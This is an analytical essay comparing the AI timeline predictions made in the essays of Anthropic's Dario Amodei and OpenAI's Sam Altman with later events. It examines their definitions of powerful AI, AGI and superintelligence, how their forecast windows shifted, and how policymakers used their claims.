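# Timeline predictions in AI chief executives' essays: what was said, what happened, and what it implies for alignment

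## What are these essays, and what do "powerful AI" and "superintelligence" mean in them?

Since 2021, the heads of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have published essays on how capable AI will become, how soon, and what society should do about it. Most are by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a direct competitor that makes the Claude models. Both write that AI may soon match or surpass the most capable people at most intellectual work, and both give rough dates. The essays are signed and dated, so readers can compare these predictions with what later happened.

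Amodei publishes his essays on a personal website. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) described what very capable AI could do for health, poverty, government and work if everything went well. Fifteen months later, he discussed the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He argued for new laws in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). The first two each run well past ten thousand words, with footnotes and a section defining terms before the main argument. He still writes in an essay style, opening the one on dangers with a scene from the film *Contact* and the one on laws with Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature from *The Lord of the Rings*, who represents legislatures.

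Altman mostly uses his personal blog, where he posted *The Intelligence Age* (2024), *Reflections* (2025), *Three Observations* (2025) and *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). These posts are conversational, and each takes less than ten minutes to read. In *Reflections* he describes how OpenAI's board fired him over a video call while he was in a Las Vegas hotel room, and a few paragraphs later he says the company knows how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in common usage means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) and *Ten years* (2025) appeared on OpenAI's blog instead. Altman signed the first, which is about 800 words long, with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and the second, an anniversary message, alone. His personal blog also contains company material. *Three Observations* begins with OpenAI's mission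 statement and ends with a footnote stating that nothing in the post changes the company's contract with Microsoft.

Amodei's two long essays focus on what happens after very capable AI arrives. In both, he says the arrival date could fill an essay of its own, then discusses it only briefly. He also hedges a good deal, calling the 2024 essay a set of guesses and writing in January 2026 that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood."

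Both men are confident enough to name dates because of the scaling laws, the observation that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. Altman writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal step up in intelligence therefore requires multiplying the resources by the same factor, so if one step takes ten times the resources, two steps take a hundred times. He adds that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the economic value of each further step grows faster than exponentially, which is why he sees no reason for investment to stop. Most of the dates in the essays come from extending the scaling curve forward.

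### Why officials and journalists read them as evidence

A chief executive sees models before the public does and decides how much computing power the next ones get, and few outsiders have either kind of information. The companies also matter to governments because they supply them. The Washington Times (2025) said in its report on *The Gentle Singularity* that Altman's views have national security consequences because OpenAI makes products for American intelligence and military customers. Amodei's essay on laws drew similar attention. Axios immediately covered it as policy news in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and within days analysts in Shanghai examined it as a policy document in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

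The clearest case of an executive's timeline reaching a government is a speech that Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, gave at a budget conference in May 2025. She said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request asking for the basis of this claim. Combs (2025) reported in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the answer pointed to statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. More than 70 scientists then signed a letter asking her to withdraw the remark, and the total soon passed 200. Two of them, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), repeated the letter's charge in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that such claims are "manifestly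 bound with their financial imperatives and not rigorous science."

The charge is fair, but the Commission had a little more support for its claim than the letter suggests. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), officials also named Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, and cited their own staff's knowledge and the scientific literature. Still, three of the four people on the list run companies that gain from high expectations. In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the Commission said it was not predicting human-level AI for the next year and meant only that progress had been faster than older forecasts, which is a much weaker claim than von der Leyen's.

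Even sympathetic readers see the conflict of interest. The writer of the newsletter Faster, Please favours rapid growth, but *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* still calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" whose essay is meant to persuade as well as inform. Gloomy essays also attract suspicion. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy, or of proposing strict rules to lock in its own lead. Amodei explained in 2024 that he seldom wrote about AI's benefits partly because company leaders who do so can sound like propagandists. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a prediction, but it doesn't settle whether the prediction is wrong. To check it, we first need to know exactly what the author predicted.

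### Amodei's definition of powerful AI

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes "powerful AI" instead. He means a single model, or several working together, with six properties:

1. Intelligence. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, mathematics, engineering, programming and writing. His examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and building difficult software from scratch.
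2. Interfaces. It can use everything that a person working remotely can use: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions, and it does all this more skilfully than the most capable humans in the world.
3. Autonomy over long tasks. It accepts work that takes hours, days or weeks and carries it out alone, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification where necessary.
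4. Control of physical tools. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. Millions of fast copies. The computers that trained it can run millions of instances of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although slow software or the physical world may hold it back.
6. Cooperation between copies. Each copy can work on its own task, or many can work together as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs.

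His summary is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The word "country" comes from the fifth property. A model running at 100 times human speed would finish a 40-hour week of work in 24 minutes, and one running at 10 times human speed would take four hours. A million copies at the lower speed would do as many hours of work as ten million people. A laboratory could therefore have a model as intelligent as a Nobel laureate and still lack powerful AI, if it didn't have enough chips to run the model on that scale.

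A system must have all of these properties at once, so one that proves new theorems but loses track of a week-long project does not qualify. Some of the properties are much easier to check than others. Speed and the number of copies are measurable, and so, with more effort, is the length of task a model can finish. "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is harder to check because no exam tests for it, and because laureates are outstanding in one field, while Amodei asks for most fields. The item on interfaces has the strictest wording. Taken literally, it would rule out a system if the best human still outperformed it at a single kind of remote work. Amodei probably did not intend that, and readers who follow the definition's general intent will date the arrival of powerful AI earlier than those who apply it literally.

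Amodei's list does not require powerful AI to have any effect on the economy. Lockwood, in public notes on superintelligence, quotes Amodei's later remark that powerful AI would be "technologically speaking" enough to do most or all jobs, and adds that Amodei allowed further years for employers to put it to use. The list also sets no condition on behaviour, so a system could have all six properties and not do what its makers want. Amodei discusses this danger, among others, in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

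In that essay, Amodei said he would "simply repeat" the definition, and he did, with a few changes of punctuation and typography, such as "10–100x" in place of "10x-100x". He used the term again in June 2026, with a link back to the 2024 text. Models improved enormously between the first essay and the third, but Amodei kept the same definition, which makes his prediction testable. He was looser in a January 2025 piece on export controls, also quoted by Lockwood, where he described AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". Beating almost everyone is much easier than beating a laureate. Amodei chose to repeat the six-part version, so it is the fairer standard for judging whether the AI of late 2026 fulfils his prediction.

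### Altman's "AGI" and "superintelligence"

Altman offers no such list, and his terms shift between essays. In *Reflections* he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", but he did not explain that understanding. He presumably meant the company's long-standing definition of AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which Time quoted alongside his post. A month later, in *Three Observations*, he called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system able to "tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". That is a lower bar, because a model can work at human level in many fields long before it outperforms people at most of what they are paid to do.

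The Microsoft footnote in the same post hints at another meaning of AGI. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* reported that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as AI able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. This definition is numerical, but it measures sales as much as intelligence, and a brilliant system that lost money would not meet it. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by* reported that Altman later conceded on a podcast that "we never defined" AGI. In an August 2026 interview with Time, he spoke of a coming internal system that, in the magazine's paraphrase, "he would call AGI", which makes his own opinion the only test.

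Sam Altman was more precise about superintelligence in 2023 than he was later. That year, he and his co-founders described it as "dramatically more capable than even AGI", which is no clearer than AGI is. But in the same post they came close to giving a test when they imagined systems that exceed expert skill in most domains and carry out as much productive activity as one of the largest corporations of the day. Nothing like that appears in the later posts on his blog. In *Reflections* he wrote of "superintelligence in the true sense of the word" without saying what the true sense was. In *The Gentle Singularity* he used the word five times, once to say that humanity was close to building it, and never defined it.

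OpenAI gave a firmer definition in April 2026, in the policy paper presented in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). As The Decoder reported it, the paper defines superintelligence as systems that outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them. This could be tested by comparing experts who have the best available tools with an AI working alone. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a ‘New Deal’*, left out the AI help and described only systems that outperform the smartest humans, which is much easier to achieve. Both versions come from a company document written for policymakers and published well after Altman's best-known predictions, so it would be a stretch to assume he meant the same thing in those predictions.

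AGI, powerful AI and superintelligence are better kept apart, though commentators often treat them as one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, glosses superintelligence as "powerful AI" when he discusses Anthropic, and Lockwood notes that people use superintelligence and AGI interchangeably. Powerful AI is clearly more capable than the AGI described in *Three Observations*. Superintelligence ordinarily means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, which is a higher bar still, though Altman's essays give no criterion for deciding when it has arrived.

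### Other terms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Altman sets a more demanding goal, that AI should act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of failure is the social media feed, which may be doing exactly what its developers asked. It is very good at keeping people scrolling, but it does this by overriding what they would prefer on reflection.

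Interpretability research tries to determine what a model is computing by examining its internal workings as well as its outputs. It matters for alignment because a model can give acceptable answers for bad reasons, which the answers alone would not reveal.

Automated AI research means using AI systems to design, train and test later AI systems. Altman described the tools of 2025 as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". People were still in charge, but the tools helped them build better tools. He wrote that if AI could do a decade's research in a year, the rate of progress would be quite different. Any timeline that assumes a steady pace would then be too long.

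A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A model with a four-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a professional four hours, though it may finish them in minutes. Its horizon at 80% is shorter because the model has to succeed more often.

A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. Few are specialists in AI. Surveys of superforecasters usually report the median forecast, which is the middle answer. If five people answer 2027, 2028, 2030, 2040 and 2100, the median is 2030, but the last answer raises the average to 2045. A single forecaster can also have a median, which is the date by which that person thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone whose median is 2035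 can therefore write, without contradiction, that the event could come next year.

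## What did Dario Amodei's essays predict, and for when?

Amodei first gave a date for powerful AI in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. In a single sentence, he wrote that it "could come as early as 2026" but might also take much longer. He then set the question aside and assumed for the rest of the essay that it would arrive reasonably soon.

An earliest-date claim like this gives a date by which something could happen and leaves open whether it probably will. Someone could honestly have written the sentence whether they gave 2026 a 5% chance or a 60% chance. His definition suggests that he thought 2026 would be early, because he noted there that computing clusters were projected to reach the size needed for the fifth property, the millions of copies, by about 2027.

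Three months later, Amodei sounded more certain. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released models that came close to American ones at lower cost, and Nvidia's share price had dropped about 17%. Amodei responded with *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), which argued for keeping advanced chips out of China. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". Most people would take "most likely" to mean more likely than not, though it could mean only that 2026 and 2027 are the likeliest pair of years, with the odds still below even. His description of this AI is looser than the six-part definition, but he seems to have had the same systems in mind, because a few lines later he calls them "countries of geniuses in a datacenter".

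In February 2025 he added an outer limit. In a statement Anthropic published after the AI Action Summit in Paris, he expected a country of geniuses "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". None of his essays gives a latest year. The limit makes his record easier to check, because if 2030 ends without powerful AI, he will have been wrong about something he called almost certain.

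In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei again gave an earliest date, writing that a country of geniuses could exist "as soon as 2026 or 2027". He worried that researchers might not have learned to read the inner workings of models by then.

The next dated claim came nine months later in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered on 26 January. Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further out. He saw "a strong chance it could be very soon", which hedges twice. Elsewhere in the essay he was less guarded. In a passage that Axios highlighted, he thought we may have AI "more capable than everyone in only 1–2 years", and "everyone" is a higher bar than a Nobel Prize winner. He also asked readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027.

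Mowshowitz noticed that Amodei wrote "could" rather than "probably will be" in the main sentence, so he didn't think Amodei was fully doubling down. He worried that Amodei was less careful in other settings, and that people would remember a stupid prediction if nothing had arrived by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz himself put the chance of arrival by then below 10%, but agreed that nobody could rule it out.

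In June 2026 Amodei made his firmest statement since the DeepSeek essay. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if the scaling laws "continue for only a year or two longer, we are likely to get" powerful AI. He again uses the word "likely", but with a condition. Meeting that timeline also requires companies to keep adding computing power at something like the present pace, which depends on money, chips and electricity. Amodei gives no probability for the condition, so readers can't work out an overall probability. He presumably thinks the condition will hold, since he cites more than a decade of evidence for it.

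### Anthropic's submission to the White House

On 6 March 2025, Anthropic answered a request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for advice on a national AI plan. The forecast in its filing differs from the one it gave in a blog post.

In the filing, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The essays hedge in the same way, but their earliest date is a little sooner. On the first page, however, Anthropic told officials that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", and it repeated this as a belief in the conclusion. Since the presidential term ends in January 2029, Anthropic was committing itself to a deadline almost two years earlier than the one Amodei had set in Paris a month before, and it left out his "almost certainly".

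Anthropic's blog post goes further still, saying that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". This gives an expected date instead of an earliest one, and narrows the range from more than a year to about six months. The post also wrongly credits the forecast to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which gives no expected date and mentions 2027 only in connection with the size of computing clusters. In the filing, Anthropic had cited the essay more carefully, as exploring such developments and their implications.

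Somebody probably dropped the hedge while shortening the forecast for the blog. Anthropic is very unlikely to have changed its mind between the two versions, because Covarrubias (2025), in *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, linked to the blog post on the same day that Anthropic filed the full text. The omission matters because busy people are more likely to read the blog post than the full text.

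Both versions are also easier to satisfy than the definition in the essays. Anthropic lists four of Amodei's six properties of powerful AI, leaving out the millions of fast copies and their ability to work together. It also requires abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners, while Amodei requires a model smarter than they are. A system that only equalled a Nobel Prize winner and ran in small numbers would meet Anthropic's definition but not Amodei's.

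Anthropic had practical reasons to give officials a near date. It was asking for tighter export controls, better security at AI laboratories and 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027, when it projected that training one leading model would need about five gigawatts. These requests are more urgent if powerful AI is two years away than if it is ten. The company may well have believed the date, but the filing records what Anthropic told the government, so Amodei's signed essays are a better source for his own predictions.

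### Why he expects it soon

Amodei's fullest explanation of the pace of progress is in the DeepSeek essay. He starts from the scaling laws and gives an invented example. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, one that costs $10 million might solve 40%, and one that costs $100 million might solve 60%.

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result for less money. Amodei's team estimated in 2020 that better algorithms improved efficiency by a factor of about 1.68 a year. In 2025 he guessed that the figure was around 4. At that rate efficiency rises sixteenfold in two years, which on his example curve adds about 24 points with no extra spending. He argues that companies put the savings into training smarter models, because those models are worth so much more.

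Developers also occasionally add a new kind of training. In 2024 it was reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a model works through problems in writing and developers reward the attempts that succeed. It worked best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and coding competitions. Companies had spent so little on it that increasing spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and Amodei expected spending to rise quickly to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

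In the January 2026 essay, Amodei relies more on the track record. He writes that the models improve smoothly while the public mood swings between the belief that AI has hit a wall and excitement over the latest breakthrough. Three years earlier, he says, the models struggled with elementary school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code, but now some of the strongest engineers he has ever met hand over almost all their coding to AI. He also cites METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, which found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a human about four hours half the time. If the exponential continues, he concludes, AI that outdoes people at practically every task "cannot possibly" be more than a few years away. He concedes that this is not certain, but says the trend has now held for a decade.

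The scaling curve is good evidence that AI will keep improving for a while, but much weaker evidence that powerful AI will arrive in any particular year, because nobody has identified the point on the curve at which a model becomes smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. Two people could accept every scaling law Amodei cites and still disagree by several years about when powerful AI will arrive. He comes closest to identifying that point when he says that another factor of ten may be the difference between an undergraduate and someone with a PhD, but he doesn't extend the comparison to laureates or to a model that can manage weeks of work alone.

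His other reason is that AI now helps to build AI, which has become central to his argument. In 2024 he discussed this only in a footnote, writing that powerful AI would probably help create still more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than readers might imagine because slow experiments and missing data would limit scientific progress however clever the models became. In January 2025 he wrote that AI systems could "eventually" help make smarter ones. A year later he said that AI was writing much of the code at Anthropic and had already substantially sped up work on the next generation of models. He thought AI might be only one to two years from the point where one generation "autonomously builds the next".

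This is a separate prediction, with an earliest date of January 2027. It could come true before powerful AI arrives, because a system might automate the design and training of its successor while remaining mediocre at biology or fiction. By June 2026, Amodei was pointing readers to internal Anthropic data on the possibility of AI automating its successor's development.

The feedback loop makes his dates harder to explain. He wrote in January 2026 that simple extrapolation probably underestimated the rate of progress because it left the loop out. A new source of faster progress should bring the expected date forward, yet he still put powerful AI one to two years away at the earliest, about as far off as he had in 2024. He doesn't say whether he had been counting on the loop all along or something else had gone more slowly than he expected.

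### How the window moved

Each text implies an earliest month for its prediction, and all but the 2024 essay also state or imply a latest date. In the table, "2026" begins in January, and "1–2 years" is counted from the month of publication.

| Published | Text | Wording | Earliest date | Later end of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | "could come as early as 2026" | January 2026 | None given |
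| January 2025 | *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* | "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" | January 2026 | December 2027 |
| February 2025 | Paris statement | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027" | January 2026 | December 2027, with 2030 as the outer limit |
| April 2025 | *The Urgency of Interpretability* | "as soon as 2026 or 2027" | January 2026 | December 2027 |
| January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | "as little as 1–2 years away" | January 2027 | January 2028 |
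| June 2026 | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | "a year or two longer" | June 2027 | June 2028 |

The earliest date predicted for powerful AI moved from January 2026 to January 2027 and then to June 2027, a shift of 17 months over 20 months. The earliest date was 15 months away in October 2024 and 12 months away in June 2026, so the minimum wait shortened by only three months despite nearly two years of very fast progress.

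Amodei did not present any of this as a change. He opens the January 2026 sentence with "As I wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*". That essay gave the date as "2026", which in October 2024 was between one and two years away. He kept the same interval in January 2026, which moved the date to 2027 or the start of 2028.

A critic can fairly call this slippage. Amodei's argument from scaling extrapolates a trend, so if AI improves at the expected pace for 15 months, powerful AI should be 15 months closer. At first, his earliest date stayed at January 2026 while the time remaining fell from 15 months to 9. Then the time remaining rose to 12 months, although the target hadn't moved, since he repeated his definition almost word for word. According to a summary of his early 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he thought technical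 progress had matched his expectations and was nearly certain of a country of geniuses by 2035. A year earlier, he had been almost certain of it by 2030.

The earliest date in a forecast has to move as time passes, even if the forecaster hasn't changed his mind, because nobody can write after January 2026 that something could arrive as early as January 2026. The 17-month shift in Amodei's earliest date is therefore poor evidence that his forecast is failing. His latest date didn't have to move in this way, and it moved only six months over 17 months of writing, from December 2027 in the DeepSeek essay to June 2028 in the policy essay. Even that figure depends on a precise reading of a phrase as loose as "a year or two". The second half of 2027 falls inside every range, and the 2024 essay doesn't exclude it. If powerful AI arrives then, Amodei can claim that all six texts were right, and only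 Anthropic's blog post will have been wrong.

On balance, Amodei's essays look more like one stable claim with wide error bars than a repeatedly postponed date. The later end of the range has slipped by roughly one month for every three that passed, so it is still getting closer. The wide error bars describe his uncertainty, but they also protect him, because almost no outcome could disprove a claim that something could come next year or take much longer. His January 2025 prediction is still the easiest to test, because it said "most likely" in 2026 or 2027, a period that ends on 31 December 2027. If he repeats "one to two years" in 2028, it will be hard to maintain that the essays make one stable claim.

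### The forecast for the years after powerful AI

Most of *Machines of Loving Grace* concerns a prediction with no calendar date. Amodei forecasts that within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI arriving, biology and medicine will make the progress that human researchers would otherwise have made in 50 to 100 years. He calls this period of roughly tenfold faster progress the compressed 21st century.

Amodei reaches his tenfold figure by looking at where progress in biology comes from. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing or cheap genome sequencing, drives more than half of the other progress in the field. He thinks many more talented researchers could raise the rate of these discoveries tenfold or more, and that powerful AI would supply those researchers. His evidence is that the same few people tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests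 skill more than luck, and that many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. This argument has some force, though missed opportunities are easier to spot afterwards, and nobody counts the equally promising ideas that led nowhere.

Amodei is very sceptical of getting a hundred years of progress in one year, because cells take time to grow, animal experiments take months, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. He is open to getting a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, because many projects could run in parallel.

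The results Amodei lists include reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, reductions of 95% or more in both cancer deaths and new cases, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan. He hopes for great progress against poverty on the same timetable. He also describes fairer courts and better public services, but is much less confident that they are feasible.

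Nobody can test this forecast yet, because its five-to-ten-year period begins only when powerful AI arrives. If that happens in June 2027, the earliest date in his latest essay, the period will end between June 2032 and June 2037. People will also disagree about when powerful AI arrived. If cancer deaths have barely fallen by 2035, a critic can say that the forecast failed, and a defender can say that powerful AI came later than people thought.

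The comparison is also hard to test, because Amodei measures progress against a century of research by unaided humans, which will not take place if he is right. He suggests estimating that century's progress from what science achieved in the 20th, which would give a rough answer. He admits that researchers might double human lifespan within the decade and not know it, since they would have to wait for people to grow old.

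The rate of discovery would give a much earlier sign than the death rates. If biology goes from about one major new technique a year to ten, researchers should notice within two or three years of the start.

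## What did Sam Altman and other chief executives predict in writing, and for when?

Amodei keeps giving dates for one milestone, powerful AI, while Altman names a new one almost every time he writes: programs that give medical advice, then superintelligence, then AI agents, then robots. Altman has made more dated predictions than Amodei, but they are harder to compare because he rarely gives a second date for the same milestone, with superintelligence the main exception.

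### Five years, ten years and the decades after

Altman's earliest predictions are his most confident. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, published on 16 March 2021, Altman (2021) wrote that within five years "computer programs that can think will read legal documents and give medical advice". Within ten years they would do assembly-line work "and maybe even become companions". In the decades after that they would do almost everything, including making new scientific discoveries. He used "will" throughout and hedged only the prediction about companions.

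The deadlines are therefore March 2026 for legal and medical work and March 2031 for factory work. Altman placed scientific discovery after 2031 and gave no end date, but by June 2025 he expected AI to produce new insights in 2026.

Altman also changed his mind about the order in which AI would take on different kinds of work. In 2021 he put factory work before scientific discovery, but in 2025 he put new insights a year before robots. In an April 2022 post about OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, he wrote that people had once expected AI to take over physical work first, then cognitive work, and creative work last, if ever. He wrote that the opposite now seemed to be happening, and took this as a reminder that predictions about AI are very difficult to make. He didn't mention that his own 2021 essay had shared part of the old assumption.

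*Moore's Law for Everything* is mostly a tax proposal, and the payment it projects is only partly a forecast about AI. Altman proposed a national fund that would collect 2.5% of the value of large companies and private land each year and divide it among American adults, who would each get about $13,500 a year "a decade from now". He assumed that $50 trillion of company value and $30 trillion of land would both double in ten years, and that the tax would then reduce the total by 15%, leaving $136 trillion. A 2.5% share of that is $3.4 trillion, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults. Company values had already doubled about once a decade for a century without AI. Only the land estimate relies on AI, because he expected land prices to rise faster than usual once people understood the change AI would bring. He added that the payment could be much higher if AI sped up growth.

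The title refers to Moore's law, the observation that computer chips become twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price at the same rate for decades. After ten years, everything would cost about a thirtieth as much. He didn't say when this would start, so we can't judge whether it is late.

Two years later, in *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote on OpenAI's blog that it was "conceivable that within the next ten years" AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. The ten years end on 22 May 2033. "Conceivable" makes this about the weakest prediction in any of these essays, because many things are conceivable that nobody expects. The wording also doesn't specify whether one system or all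 AI systems together would do the work of a giant company. AI as a whole could reach that level years before any single system did.

### "A few thousand days"

Altman made his best-known prediction in *The Intelligence Age* on 23 September 2024: "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". He added that it might take longer, but that he was confident we would get there. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, reported the prediction the next day as a sign that AI could overtake people sooner than many expect. Counting in days probably helped to give that impression, since few people can work out in their heads that 3,000 days is a bit over eight years.

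| Days after 23 September 2024 | Date | Share of the wait that had passed by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 June 2027 | 80% |
| 2,000 | 16 March 2030 | 40% |
| 3,000 | 10 December 2032 | 27% |
| 4,000 | 6 September 2035 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 2 June 2038 | 16% |

By 6 December 2026, 804 days had passed since "The Intelligence Age" said superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". "A few thousand" has to mean at least two thousand, so the earliest date is in March 2030. The upper limit is subjective, but most people would stop using the phrase at around five thousand days, which would be June 2038.

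The absence of superintelligence in 2026 or 2029 is therefore no evidence against Altman's prediction. If it arrived in 2027 or 2028, he would have been too cautious. Taken strictly, his sentence doesn't rule out any date, because he called the arrival only "possible", allowed for a longer wait, and gave no deadline by which he was confident it would come.

Altman's range for superintelligence begins 21 months after June 2028, the latest date that Amodei's June 2026 essay implies for powerful AI. Both predictions could be right, because superintelligence is a higher bar. Powerful AI could arrive in about 2028 and take a couple of years or more to become superintelligence.

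Altman later leaned towards the early end. In September 2025 he predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030, his boldest prediction up to that point according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025). If he meant superintelligence, 2030 corresponds to between 1,900 and 2,300 days, about as few as "a few thousand" can mean.

### Agents in 2025

In January 2025, Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, whereas a chatbot mainly answers questions. Altman had used the same phrase in 2021, when he wrote that the price of many kinds of labour would fall towards zero once a sufficiently powerful AI "joins the workforce".

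Agents can join the workforce much more easily than they can materially change what companies produce. A firm that gives one agent a trial job has arguably brought it into the workforce, but a material change in output should be visible in the firm's results. Altman hedged both predictions with "we believe" and "may".

These forecasts soon lost their hedges when they were summarised. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, recalls that Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from being very smart to doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Axios shortened this to "2025 is the year of AI agents". Anthropic also dropped the hedge from its forecast when it summarised its White House filing in a blog post. Looking back on the year, Newport assumes in his title that the agents hadn't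 arrived.

Altman also said in *Reflections* that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but he didn't say when it would. VentureBeat noticed the missing date and supplied one from an interview that Bloomberg had just published, in which he said AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term". That term ends in late January 2029. Two months later, Anthropic gave the White House the same deadline for powerful AI. Altman said "probably" where Anthropic said "will", and AGI as he defines it is easier to reach than powerful AI.

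### Claims for 2035

Altman gave no date for AGI in his February 2025 post *Three Observations* either, though he opened it by saying that systems pointing towards AGI were coming into view. Siegler wrote in *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations* that he read the post the day it came out and again the next day, and still had a hard time working out what to make of it.

The essay's dated claims concern 2035. Altman wrote that in a decade "perhaps everyone on earth" would be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person could in 2025. Near the end he went further, writing that by 2035 any one person "should be able to marshall" as much intellectual capacity as the whole population had in 2025.

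Altman's price trend leads to nearly that number. If a person in 2025 can afford AI that does as much thinking as one human, and the price falls tenfold every year, the same money buys the thinking of ten humans in 2026 and ten billion in 2035. About eight billion people were alive in 2025. Altman doesn't say that he reached the claim this way, but the match is close enough that he may have.

The calculation assumes that AI already equalled a person in 2025, at a price an ordinary person could pay. It also assumes that the fall in prices will last ten years, though Altman's evidence covered only early 2023 to mid-2024, when the price of a token (the small chunk of text in which companies bill for AI) fell about 150-fold between two OpenAI models. Finally, it assumes enough chips for eight billion people to do this at once, which lower prices alone don't guarantee.

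"Should" is also ambiguous. In the same sentence, Altman wrote that everyone "should have access to unlimited genius", which reads as a hope about fairness. If the clause about 2035 is also a hope, it isn't a forecast that could turn out wrong.

In the same post, Altman imagined a software engineering agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision, would not have the biggest new ideas, and would be surprisingly bad at some things. Altman said only that such an agent would exist "eventually". With a date, this would have been an excellent prediction, because testers could check nearly all of it.

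### Insights in 2026 and robots in 2027

Altman came closest to a year-by-year schedule in *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025, in which he expressed less confidence about each successive year. He wrote that 2025 "has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work", that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", and that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real world".

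The sentence about 2025 reports something that had already happened. It also replaces January's prediction, that agents would change the output of companies, with the weaker claim in June that they could do real cognitive work, and it doesn't mention the change. Many people would have said the same of ChatGPT two years earlier.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz called the schedule bold, except for the word "may" and depending on what the key phrases mean. They could mean very little. Robots have done at least one real-world task, welding cars, since the 1960s, so Altman must have meant robots that can handle many different tasks in places that haven't been set up for them. "Novel insights" could cover anything from a small lemma to a new theory of physics.

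Altman's claims about later years are even vaguer. He wrote that how much more one person could get done in 2030 than in 2020 would be "a striking change". He also wrote that the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways, since people would still love their families and swim in lakes, but were "likely going to be wildly different" in other important ways. Both statements are reasonable, but one or the other will fit almost any decade. For 2035 he gave examples such as solving high-energy physics one year and beginning to colonise space the next, each qualified with "maybe".

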